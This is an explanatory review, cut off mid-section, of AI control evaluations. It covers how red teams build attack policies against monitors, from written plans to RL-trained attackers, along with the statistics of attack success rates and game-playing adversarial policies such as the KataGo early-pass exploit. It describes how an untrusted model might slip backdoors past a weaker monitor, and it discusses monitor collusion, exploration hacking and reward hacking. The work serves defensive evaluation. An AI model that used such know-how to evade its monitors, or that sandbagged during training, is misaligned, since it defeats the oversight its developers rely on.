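# AI-generated and reinforcement-learning-trained attack policies for control evaluations

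## Control evaluations and the ways to produce an attacker

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI system would prevent harm if the system were trying to cause it. The evaluators split into a red team, which plays the part of the AI system and tries to do damage, and a blue team, which builds and operates the safeguards. These may include a second model that reads everything the first one writes, limits on what the system can reach, and a rule that a person must approve certain actions. If the red team rarely succeeds, the developer has some reason to think that a hostile system would rarely succeed either, though how much reason depends on how good the red team was. Traditionally, people have devised the red team's attacks, but language models can now do this too, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, can turn a model into a specialist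 attacker.

AI control, the research field behind these tests, allows for the possibility that a developer will fail to notice that a model is misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Other tests look for the misalignment itself. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, a memorandum from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix (2025) recommend those tests too, but compare control measures to a second parachute and point out that finding no sign of scheming (secretly pursuing such goals) does not prove that there is none.

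A control evaluation does not consider the model's actual intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, uses control evaluations in a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system's risks are low enough. A developer can argue that a model is too weak to do the harm in question, but once the model is strong enough, the case has to rest on the safeguards, which control evaluations test. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the same risks into means, motive and opportunity, and treats the rate at which models get past the controls as a direct measure of the remaining opportunity. This slightly overstates what the rate shows, because it measures only the opportunity available to the attacker used in the evaluation.

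### One test in order

The DeepMind plan uses a coding assistant as its example. The testers give an ordinary programming task to a capable model, which they treat as untrusted, and give the red team a harmful goal to pursue under cover of that task, which is to leave a backdoor (a hidden means of unauthorized access) in the code. At the start, the testers also specify which models count as trusted, what the red team may see and change, what the blue team may do in response, and which outcomes count as harm. The plan concentrates on catastrophic outcomes, partly because they are easier to define than a general failure to be beneficial.

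The attack policy is the rule, prompt or trained model that determines what the attacker does at each step of the test, such as what the untrusted model writes in the coding example. It can be as short as a paragraph of instructions.

The attack policy runs against a target, which is the system, model or set of safeguards under test. Here, a weaker model that the developer trusts monitors the code and flags whatever looks suspicious. The developer picks a weaker model because a strong one might be misaligned and collude with the model it monitors. Testers can target that monitor alone or all the safeguards around the assistant. The choice matters because an attack that gets past the monitor may still face human review. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report on the full set of control measures.

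A scorer, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the attack succeeded. For a backdoor, the scorer has to establish that it works and that the safeguards missed it, and a program can check much of this by running the code. Less clearly defined harms need judgement, and testers often use a language model for this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system, acknowledges that such scorers share the biases and failings of the models they evaluate, and that human review reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A scoring error is any gap between what the scorer counts and what the testers meant to measure.

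The result is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the scorer records a success within a stated number of attempts. The rate can depend heavily on that number. If an attack gets through one time in twenty, an attacker with a single try per case scores 5%. With ten tries per case, the same attack against the same safeguards scores about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the tries are independent. Which figure is more realistic depends on the deployment. If a developer would shut a system down after catching it once, the ten-try figure overstates the danger.

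The rate is not enough on its own, because a monitor that flagged every line of code would push it to zero and be useless. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask for the frequency of false alarms alongside the share of bad behaviour that a monitor catches. Pistillo and Stix go further and want agencies to set acceptable failure rates before testing starts, in a plan that also records the red team's hours, experience, resources and access. They acknowledge that nobody can yet name a precise threshold for scheming, but such a plan at least stops testers from choosing a standard after seeing the result.

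### Why a weak attacker shows little

Good safeguards produce a low attack success rate, and so does a poor attack. The number by itself cannot separate the two.

A defence can block one way of finding a weakness without removing the weakness, as happened in research on image classifiers, which are programs that name what is in a picture. Small changes to the pixels can make a classifier give the wrong name. An attacker with full access can calculate these changes using the gradient, which measures how the output shifts as each pixel changes. Many papers at a large machine-learning conference in 2018 proposed defences that in effect disrupted this calculation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recounts that within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had designed better attacks, which completely defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the other.

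That case is old and concerns images, but the same difficulty applies to control evaluations. In the title of a November 2026 case study, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said that the choice of attack policy can make evaluations of monitors misleading. A failed attack is still informative if the people behind it had skill, time and a reason to succeed. The DeepMind plan calls such a failure "some evidence" of robustness, which seems about right.

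Drawing on earlier work by Korbak and colleagues, Pistillo and Stix turn this point into a requirement. The developer should have evidence that the human red team was at least as good at subverting the safeguards as a misaligned model could be, and that the safeguards are likely to work at least as well in deployment as they did in the test. Much of the disagreement over where attack policies should come from is about how to meet this requirement.

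### Four sources of attack policies

People can write the attack policy themselves. In a control evaluation, this often means writing a plan or a set of instructions for the untrusted model to carry out, because the harm has to come through that model's output. People supply all the ideas, wording and knowledge of the setting. They read the results and revise the plan between rounds, which is slow. Afterwards, anyone can read the plan and ask the person who wrote it what it was for.

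People can prompt a language model to invent attacks for them by describing the task, the rules and the harmful goal. They also need a way to discard proposals that break the rules or don't serve the goal. In the simplest version, the model gets no feedback and relies on what it learned in training. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* describes a more elaborate version in which a language-model agent takes an operator's objective, selects from more than 45 attack strategies and assembles the test. The operator can redirect the agent at every step. The agent sometimes misreads the objective or picks a poor strategy. Reviewers can inspect the prompt, the proposed attacks and any reasons the model wrote down, though the stated reasons may not be what led to the attacks.

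In repeated search, a program tries a batch of candidate attacks on the target, keeps the ones that score best, varies them, and repeats the process until the budget runs out. People have to provide starting candidates, a way of varying them, and a scorer reliable enough to run unattended. The feedback is a score for each candidate and sometimes the target's response. At the end, the testers have the best-scoring attack and a log of the others. They know that the attack worked on this target, but they can't tell from the log why it worked. An attack fitted closely to one target may also not work on another.

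Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. The learner isn't shown correct answers. It starts with a policy, a set of probabilities for the actions it might take in each situation, and tries something. A scorer returns a number, the reward, and the training program shifts the probabilities so that actions followed by high rewards become more common. It repeats this thousands or millions of times to raise the average reward. Suppose an attacker has two kinds of attack, A, which works 10% of the time, and B, which works 30% of the time, and each success earns a reward of 1. Choosing evenly between them earns an average of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 per attempt. After some training, the attacker might choose B nine times in ten, which raises the average to 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.28. If neither attack ever worked, every reward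 would be zero, and the rewards would give no basis for changing the probabilities. Because only the reward counts, a learner that finds a way to earn it without doing the intended task will do more of that, which researchers call reward hacking.

With RL, people build the practice environments, define the reward and pay for the computing, but they don't write the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained this way to carry out prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page or file so that an AI system reading it obeys the attacker. For each environment, OpenAI specified what the attacker could control and what counted as success. The attacker earned reward for causing a valid failure, while the defending models, trained at the same time, earned reward for resisting and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI had already used RL in red-teaming a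 browser agent about seven months earlier, according to its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Testers can also freeze the defender and train only the attacker.

Unlike search, which produces an attack, RL trains a policy that can produce new attacks in situations it has not encountered. Because the policy is stored in the model's weights, nobody can read it as a plan, but testers can inspect the record of rewards and as many sample attacks as they choose to generate.

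In practice, people combine the four sources freely. For example, a person may write the instructions from which a search starts, and RL for this purpose usually starts from a language model that can already propose attacks. The attacking model's bad behaviour can also come from something other than a prompt. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of a research agenda, lists several ways to build a deliberately misaligned model for testing, including RL, tampering with the training data, and steering the model's internal activity while it runs.

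### Keeping people, or replacing them

A human-written attack has a known purpose. If an attack written to probe one check fails, its author can conclude that the check held. A team can also run the same attack against last year's safeguards and this year's and compare the results. Authors can keep the attacker realistic by giving it only the knowledge and opportunities that a misaligned model would have. An attacker that has practised many thousands of times on the safeguards under test has an advantage that a deployed model might never get, and the resulting distortion is an access error. AISI raises a related worry about alignment tests: an input can become so adversarial that it simply breaks the model, and the response is then no longer evidence of misalignment.

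However, OpenAI says that human red-teaming exercises take a long time to design and run, and that they cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety it needs. Volume matters less for an evaluation, which can use fewer attacks than OpenAI wanted for training its next model. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* reports that even comprehensive automated assessments take days instead of weeks, based on its own team's internal operations; its three-hour case study used a limited set of attacks. But training an attacker can also be demanding. Wallace (2026), in *GPT-Red*, says OpenAI's attacker used compute on the scale of some of the company's largest RL runs. That much compute makes sense for a developer that will use the attacker repeatedly, but much less for a team testing one safeguard.

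People also run out of ideas for attacks, and colleagues with similar training are likely to miss the same ones. An AI model that proposes hundreds of attacks may not share their blind spots, although it may have its own.

Skill is the more serious problem. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument from safeguards to become much harder to sustain once models surpass people in the relevant fields, especially software engineering and cybersecurity, because such models may find weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them. A human red team could then no longer claim to be as skilled as the model it stands in for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, already lists AI systems' ability to undermine control as a major practical challenge for safety testing.

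Using a capable model as the attacker answers this objection only if the model does its best. RL can reinforce only what the model tries, so a model that avoided its strongest attacks during training would never be rewarded for them. AISI calls this exploration hacking and lists whether it happens in practice as an open question.

AISI has proposed training attack policies with RL for control evaluations, and *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026) has already used automated search in one. Measurements of what a learned attacker adds are scarcer for control evaluations than for other adversarial tests, as one would expect in a field that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes as nascent. The evidence below comes mainly from games, aircraft and vehicle simulators, and attempts to make language models misbehave. Applying results from games to control evaluations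 is an inference, because a game has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while a control evaluation has rules its designers chose and a scorer that may be wrong.

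## Theory: what one attacker's success or failure proves

A control evaluation tries one attack policy, or perhaps a few dozen, but the developer wants to know what the best possible attacker could do. Most of the reasoning that connects the results of those attempts to the best possible attacker comes from research on games and image classifiers.

Suppose that the target stays the same throughout the test. The rules allow a certain set of attack policies, Π, which covers everything the attacker could do with the permitted information, tools and number of attempts. For each policy π in that set, let S(π) be the true probability that it succeeds on a case of the kind under test. The worst case is the largest of these probabilities:

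W = max S(π), taken over every π in Π

It follows that S(π) ≤ W for any allowed policy. If an attack policy's true success rate is 12%, the worst case is at least 12%. This gives no upper bound on the worst case, because an untried policy might succeed 60% of the time. A policy that never succeeds proves only that W is at least zero, which was already known.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, worked this out for image classifiers. They wanted to measure the average loss when an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each image. Nobody can compute this exactly, so researchers use the changes that a particular attack finds, which gives an estimate that is "biased downwards". This bias can reverse the ranking of two defences. In one set of tests, a classifier defended by PixelDefend labelled 75% of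 images correctly under the kind of attack PixelDefend's inventors had used, compared with 47% for adversarial training (training the classifier on attacked images). Stronger attacks cut PixelDefend's figure to below 10% but barely changed the figure for adversarial training.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures, because one genuine success shows that the safeguards can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and point out that it doesn't require a success rate.

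### Why a fixed target helps

Finding a strong attack policy looks like a contest between two players, which is awkward to train for because each side's best move depends on what the other side is learning. Holding the target fixed removes that difficulty. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the argument for simulated robots that wrestle or take penalty kicks. An attacker controls one robot, and an already trained "victim" controls the other. The simulator takes the current situation s, the attacker's action a and the victim's action v, and works out the next situation, T(s, a, v). Because the victim always draws its action from the same probabilities in a given situation, the attacker can fold the victim into the simulator:

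T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from the victim's fixed policy in situation s

A frozen opponent is part of the environment, so the attacker faces a Markov decision process, the standard single-learner problem that RL algorithms are designed to solve. In a control evaluation, the transition function T′ would include the monitor's flags and the rules for what happens after a flag. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen opponent realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. The argument is weaker for safeguards that include human reviewers, who may become more suspicious after the first few attacks.

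*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the result. An attacker with full knowledge of the environment and the victim can plan an optimal attack. An attacker without that knowledge can learn one with any off-the-shelf learning algorithm, by attacking the same victim afresh in each episode. This also works against victims with a memory, such as a monitor that reads a whole session before deciding. The paper proves that the work required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That guarantee is of limited help in a coding evaluation, where the size depends on the number of possible situations, including every state of the files and the conversation. In practice, training stops when the budget runs out, and the theorem does not show how close the attacker is to optimal at that point.

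The bound also no longer holds once the target changes. After Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim to resist one attacker, they trained a new attacker that beat it. Running an old attack policy against updated safeguards therefore shows whether the developer fixed the old weakness, but provides little evidence about W.

### Best response and exploitability

A policy that reaches the worst case is a best response to the target. In general, a player's best response is the strategy that earns that player the most against a fixed opponent. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is also the strategy that costs the opponent the most. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write v(π, σ) for the defender's average score when it follows policy π and its opponent follows σ. The best response b(π) is the opponent's policy that makes this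 score as low as possible:

b(π) = the σ that minimises v(π, σ)

Exploitability compares that score with v*, the score the defender would get if both sides played optimally:

exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, optimal play means choosing each move a third of the time, and v* is 0. Suppose the target plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. That is the best response, so the target's exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

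Timbers and colleagues note that an optimal rock-paper-scissors player, who chooses at random, gains nothing on average even against a target that always plays rock. A player who is excellent in general can therefore be a poor test of a particular opponent. For the same reason, an attack policy written to do reasonably well against any monitor might miss an obvious weakness in the monitor under test, which is an argument for training the policy against that monitor.

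When a policy specifies play for every seat in a game, researchers average over the seats. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, use the current form:

e(π) = (1/n) × Σ [best score player i could get by switching alone − player i's score under π]

Here n is the number of players, and the sum runs over all of them. A value of zero means the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

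Control evaluations have no known equivalent of v*, because nobody knows how much damage the best possible safeguards would let through. Testers instead report the attack success rate, which estimates only the attacker's side of the formula. Exploitability also ignores how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player who loses to one obscure line and a player who resigns every game are equally exploitable, so Timbers and colleagues suggest also looking at how much training the attacker needed. This seems worth doing for safeguards too, because an attack found in an hour of training is a more pressing problem than one that took a month on a large cluster.

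### Using several attackers

If testers know the true success rates of several attack policies, the worst-case success rate is at least as high as the highest of them. Adding a weak policy takes time and compute but doesn't reduce this lower bound, so testers can include both a human-written plan and an RL-trained policy. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) follows this rule, taking the highest success rate among several attacks for each pairing of attacking model and target. Averaging would understate the worst case, because an attacker with a choice would use the most successful policy. If nine policies never succeed and a tenth succeeds 40% of the time, the average is 4%, but the worst case is at least 40%.

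Counting a case as a success if any of the attackers succeeds on it can give a higher success rate than the best single policy achieves. Suppose three policies each succeed on 10% of cases, and no two succeed on the same case. The best single policy scores 10%, but at least one of the three works in 30% of cases. The higher figure is fair if the attacker can tell in advance which policy suits which case, since choosing among them is then itself an attack policy. It is also fair if the rules allow three attempts per case. Otherwise it overstates how often the attacker would succeed.

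Published comparisons do not always distinguish these. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which a method for getting language models to comply with harmful requests scored 89% and its rival 31%. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. They also sent unmodified requests 50 times each to one of the better-defended models in another study and recorded successes on 83% of the requests. That study's best method had scored 88%, though with a different scorer.

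### Three errors

W describes the worst case under the rules of the test, but a developer needs to know the worst case in deployment. Apart from chance, the measured rate can differ from the deployment worst case in three ways.

Search error is W − S(π), the shortfall between the attack policy that the testers found and the best one that the rules allowed. It can't be negative, so it always makes the target look safer than it is. Timbers and colleagues ran into it when they trained an attacker against successive versions of a chess program. The attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that the attacker, which started from scratch, never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The results alone can't distinguish such a learner from a sound target. (How far learned attackers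 fall short in games small enough to solve exactly is a measured quantity, covered under games.)

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a search would have found a weakness if there were one, which is more tractable than asking whether a weakness exists. For a control evaluation, testers could plant a weakness in the safeguards and see whether the attacker finds it. Success would not prove that the attacker can find subtler weaknesses, but failure would be a good reason to distrust its other failures as evidence that the safeguards work.

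Access error can raise or lower W. If the attacker gets more information or practice than a real one would, Π grows and W stays the same or rises. If it lacks something a real attacker would have, Π shrinks and W stays the same or falls. In poker, Timbers and colleagues stop their attacker from searching with knowledge of the hidden cards, because a legitimate opponent would not have it. Li and colleagues, who used a language model to write game-playing programs, ran automated checks that the programs were not using hidden information. Both precautions guard against an attacker that is too strong. Uesato and colleagues describe an attacker with too little access: a defended classifier lost little accuracy when attackers prepared their images on a similar model, but an attacker with direct access could have made it wrong every time.

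Scoring error also runs in both directions, and Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for it. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the scorer recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose a scorer recognises 90% of real successes and counts 5% of failures as successes. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will average 47.5%, which is slightly too low. If the true rate is 2%, the measured rate will average 6.7%, more than three times too high. The two errors cancel out when the true rate is one third. Good safeguards are supposed to produce rates near zero, where false successes distort the measured rate most, so a scorer that looks accurate on an ordinary mix of cases may be badly wrong on a control evaluation.

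The formula treats the two error rates as constants, but they can vary between targets and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a scorer is 80% accurate on each of two systems with a true success rate of 50%, yet measures 60% for one and 46% for the other. Nonsense strings that confuse a language model may also confuse the scorer reading its reply. RL adds the risk of reward hacking, so testers need to audit the successes before counting them.

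These errors can offset one another. Suppose the worst-case attack success rate in deployment is 10%. Extra access raises the worst case in the test to 15%, the search finds a policy that succeeds 9% of the time, and false successes lift the measured rate to 11%. That result is close to the true 10% only by coincidence. It is also higher, so a measured rate is not automatically a lower bound on the real danger. The lower-bound argument applies to true successes by an attacker with realistic access.

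### No successes in 300 runs

Luck enters even if there is no error of any other kind. If an attack policy's true success rate is p, the probability of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a medical paper on small trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, gives the solution:

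upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs this comes to 0.99%, and the common shortcut of 3/n gives 1%. Testers who saw no successes in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that this policy, on cases like these and with this scorer, succeeds no more than about 1% of the time. They have no bound for any other policy. The calculation accounts only for the number of runs. Another medical paper, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

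The runs also have to be independent. If the monitor is deterministic, repeating the same attack on the same task 300 times yields only one observation.

Spreading the same number of runs over more policies makes testers less likely to leave out a dangerous policy, but more likely to try it and not notice. If testers divide 300 runs equally among 20 policies and see no successes, each policy has had 15 tries, and the upper bound on its success rate is 18%. The average rate across the 20 is still below about 1%, but one policy could succeed 18% of the time while the other nineteen never succeed, and the test would have a 5% chance of missing it.

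### The best of twenty

When attackers succeed more than a few times, the measured success rate of the top attacker tends to overstate its true rate, because attackers rank first partly by luck. Suppose that 20 policies each truly succeed 10% of the time and that testers try each one 50 times. Each policy gets 5 successes on average, but some get 3 and some get 8. The highest of the 20 counts averages a little over 9, so the "best" policy appears to succeed about 18% of the time although it is no better than the rest. Statisticians call this selection bias, and in auctions it is called the winner's curse.

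van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the effect is general. If each estimate is right on average, the highest of them is, on average, at least as high as the true maximum, and it is strictly higher unless the truly best option is certain to come out on top. He cites an experiment by Varma and Simon in which the true error of a learning program was 50%, but the best of its tested settings appeared to have an error of 41.7%.

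The remedy is to choose the policy on one set of cases and measure it on another. In the example, the chosen policy would then average 10%. Van Hasselt shows that this procedure never overestimates the true maximum on average and sometimes underestimates it, because the first round may pick the wrong policy. No method is unbiased for every set of options, but underestimating is more acceptable in a control evaluation because the retested rate is still, on average, a lower bound on the true maximum. The retest also needs enough cases to give a precise estimate. With 500 fresh cases, a true rate of 10% would usually produce a measured rate between about 7% and 13%.

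As a related check, *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends running each attack many times instead of recording whether it worked once. This separates reliable attacks from lucky ones, but testing on fresh cases is still necessary because an attack can work reliably on the task it was selected for and fail on others.

### Is a practised attacker realistic?

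One objection to RL-trained attackers is that they can practice over many attempts, so their success rate overstates the danger if a deployed model would get only one.

The objection that the attacker has had practice applies only to its successes. If a practiced attacker still fails, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work, provided that the training worked. The objection also concerns the attacker's preparation, not the test. Testers can train an attacker over thousands of episodes that each allow a single attempt and end when the monitor catches it. The finished policy then operates under the one-try rule, and the remaining question is whether a deployed model could arrive at such a policy without the practice.

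An attacker that hasn't practised might do as well as a trained one if it were more capable than the model in the test. A stronger model could work out in advance what a weaker one learns by trial and error, so training the weaker model would be a way to imitate skill that the testers don't have. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gives some evidence that training and reasoning during the task can substitute for each other. Jones trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the computation when choosing its moves. Jones suggests that choosing a move takes relatively little computation because it deals with one position, while training has to prepare for all of them.

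Hex is only one simple game. A Hex program can search ahead because it has the exact rules and can play out any continuation, which is usually not possible in control evaluations. A deployed model could do the same only if it could predict how the safeguards would respond. The reply to the objection therefore fails when an attack depends on facts about the particular target that skill alone would not reveal.

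Gleave and colleagues' robots are a clear example of such dependence. Their attacker had to stop a runner from reaching a line, and it won 86% of the time by lying on the ground in odd positions, against 47% for a normal opponent. The runner won 99% of the time when it could not see the attacker's position, which shows that the attacker was not good at blocking. In a sumo game, where falling over meant losing, the trained attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it 88% of the time, but the same approach won only 62% and 45% of the time against two other victims trained in the same way from different random starting points. An expert at either game would have had no reason to try these tactics and no way of knowing which opponents they would work on.

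A deployed model may know something about its target, however. It might come from the same model family as the monitor, its training data might describe the safeguards, or it might have access to records of what went uncaught in earlier sessions. How much practice is realistic therefore depends on the deployment. Wallace describes one set-up from OpenAI's tests of its trained attacker, in which the attacker worked through ten data-theft scenarios in sequence, choosing which to try next and using lessons from earlier attempts. That would be more realistic for an agent that keeps its memory between sessions than for one that starts each session blank.

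Testers can get some evidence on whether an attacker's success comes from practice against one monitor rather than general skill by training it against one version of the monitor and testing it against another that does the same job but was trained differently. If the attack still works, it probably relies on a weakness that a capable model could anticipate. If it stops working, the original success rate is informative only about attackers that could have studied that exact monitor, and the developer has to decide whether the deployed model could have done so.

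## Games: learned opponents against exact answers and human-written rules

In a game small enough to solve exactly, researchers can measure search error directly by comparing the attack that training produced with the best possible attack. Timbers and colleagues did this in the bluffing games Liar's Dice, where players bid on dice they hide from each other, and Leduc poker, a miniature poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. For any fixed player of either game, a computer can go through every possible course of play and find the exact best response.

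The attacker combined search with a neural network, much as the strongest Go programs do. On its turn, it sampled possibilities for the target's hidden dice or cards, giving more weight to those that made the target's earlier moves likely. It then simulated continuations, drawing the target's replies from the target's real policy and using the network to estimate the outcome where each simulation stopped. Because the search spends most of its effort on moves that look good, the attacker favoured the move it had explored most. Afterwards, the training program adjusted the network towards the actual result and the moves the search had preferred, which gave the next search better estimates. This method requires the attacker to look up the target's probabilities in any situation. Testers can arrange that for a monitor they run themselves, but a deployed model would normally lack that access.

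The target was a player trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard RL algorithm. It was slightly more exploitable than a player that moves at random. In Liar's Dice the attacker won 1.53 points per game out of a possible 1.58, or 97%, and in Leduc poker it won 4.46 out of 4.78, or 93%. Each score is the sum of the attacker's winnings from the two seats, so it is twice the exploitability averaged over seats.

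Most of the shortfall seems to come from the neural network. Against a player that moves at random in Leduc poker, the attacker found 86% of the available winnings when a network supplied its estimates, but 99.6% when it used a table with a separate entry for every situation. Such a table is feasible only in tiny games. An attacker in a control evaluation would have to use a network, and there would be no exact answer to compare its result with.

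CFR+, an algorithm that converges on optimal play in games like these, produced a Leduc poker player that was almost unexploitable but did much worse than the specialist, winning only 30% of what could be won from the A2C player. In Liar's Dice, the CFR+ player won 87%.

### A poker rule that people wrote

Exact answers also exist for some very simple players of a much larger game, two-player no-limit Texas hold'em with bets restricted to a few sizes. One player always folds, another always calls, and a third acts at random. Timbers and colleagues used these players to compare their attacker with local best response, an attack that poker researchers designed by hand.

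The unit is the big blind, the larger of poker's two compulsory opening bets, and each figure is again the sum of the results from both seats. A player that always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, for a total of 1.50.

| Game | Target | Hand-designed attack | Learned attacker | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | A2C player | – | 1.53 | 1.58 |
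| Leduc poker | A2C player | – | 4.46 | 4.78 |
| Texas hold'em | Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Texas hold'em | Always calls | 2.31 | 1.61 | 2.33 |
| Texas hold'em | Acts at random | 5.69 | 8.71 | 8.80 |

Local best response, a hand-designed attack, does only a shallow search and values each option as if the opponent will call for the rest of the hand. That assumption holds against the player that always calls, so local best response found 99% of the available winnings. It fails against the random player, where a good attack also has to plan several steps ahead. Against that player, local best response found 65% of the available winnings and the learned attacker found 99%.

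This explains the rule's success against the caller better than it explains the learned attacker's failure. A player that calls every bet is about as simple an opponent as poker offers, yet the learned attacker missed 31% of what was available. Someone who saw only the figure of 1.61 would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

If Timbers and colleagues had run both attacks and kept the higher figure for each target, they would have come within about 1% of the exact answer all three times. The targets were artificial, so one should not expect the same precision elsewhere. Using two attackers is still worthwhile because the two attacks failed for unrelated reasons. In a control evaluation, the counterpart of the poker rule would be a plan written by someone who knows how the monitor tends to behave. The plan would do very well if its author's belief about the monitor was right.

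Hand-designed rules have search error too. Local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet the pot or go all in. Extra options can never reduce the winnings of a true best response, so the rule was using them badly.

Training an attacker also takes far more computation than calculating the exact answer in small games. Finding the exact best response in Leduc poker takes about 30 microseconds, while the learned attacker needed 150 seconds, about five million times as long. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's machine-learning chips for a day, and needing that much computation kept them from tuning the training settings. They recommend the method only for games in which exact calculation is infeasible. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the computation required as a reason not to train an attacker, and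 proposes searching directly for situations in which a target plays badly.

### When the attacker never wins

The failure in the chess runs matters more for control evaluations than the shortfall of a few per cent in Leduc poker. The target was a copy of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Three separate runs ended similarly, with an attacker that could beat an early version of the target but none of the later ones.

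Those later versions still had weaknesses. With search switched on, the trained program could beat Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at strength level 5 but no higher, so better play than the target's was certainly possible. The attacker probably didn't find such play because it never won a game to learn from.

An untrained attacker that wins one game in a million has about a 1% chance of winning even once in 10,000 practice games. An attacker that starts by winning one game in a hundred wins about 100 times in the same practice. After training, the first may have a success rate of zero and the second a rate near 100%, even though both used the same algorithm and budget and had equally good attacks available.

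A strict monitor could likewise keep an attacker in a control evaluation from learning. If the monitor catches everything the untrained attacker tries, training leaves the attack success rate unchanged. Testers can detect this from the record of rewards, which would be flat throughout, so a reported failure by an RL-trained attacker is hard to interpret without that record.

Timbers and colleagues suggest starting the attacker's network from what it can learn by watching the target play itself. Another remedy is to begin with easier opponents, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* to attack KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

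### KataGo and the early pass

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that with 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

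The attacker trained only against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could place stones and pass like any other player. During its search, it could also run KataGo's network on positions of its choosing to see how KataGo would reply, but it could not read the network's internal weights. It learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The attacker's network started out random, as in the chess runs, partly to encourage unusual play. Wang and colleagues then trained it on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers had published its whole training history, so the attacker could start against an old, weak version and move to a later one when it won often enough. For the second attack, Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more and more search. The attacker could also learn something from lost games, because KataGo's training method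 includes side tasks, such as predicting which player will own each point on the board at the end.

The attacker could learn from its wins against the early versions, but it apparently did not learn its final attack from them. In the runs that led to the second attack, strategies that worked against an early version did not work well against later ones, and the final attack did not work well against the earliest version. The same might be true of a curriculum of progressively stricter monitors. If so, success against the easy monitors would be little evidence that the attacker could beat the strictest one.

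The first result was an attacker that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's newest network playing without search, a version about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), or 0.13% of what KataGo's own training had used. Human amateurs could easily beat this attacker, even though KataGo beats strong players. Wang and colleagues were looking for a circular result like this, because otherwise the attacker might just have been a better Go player, which anyone can get by training KataGo for longer.

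The attacker won by exploiting the rule for ending the game. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker secured a small corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo's network passed, the attacker passed too, and the computer counted the board as it stood. The attacker scored its corner, but KataGo got nothing for its large area because the attacker's stones were still there.

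A little search weakened this attack. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard attacker, but it still lost 88% when the attacker simulated KataGo's search in full.

### Whether wins on a scoring rule count

Two people finishing the same game would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead (unable to escape capture), taken them off the board, and given KataGo the win. Critics therefore suspected that KataGo had passed because it had learned to play as people do, and that the attacker was winning on a technicality.

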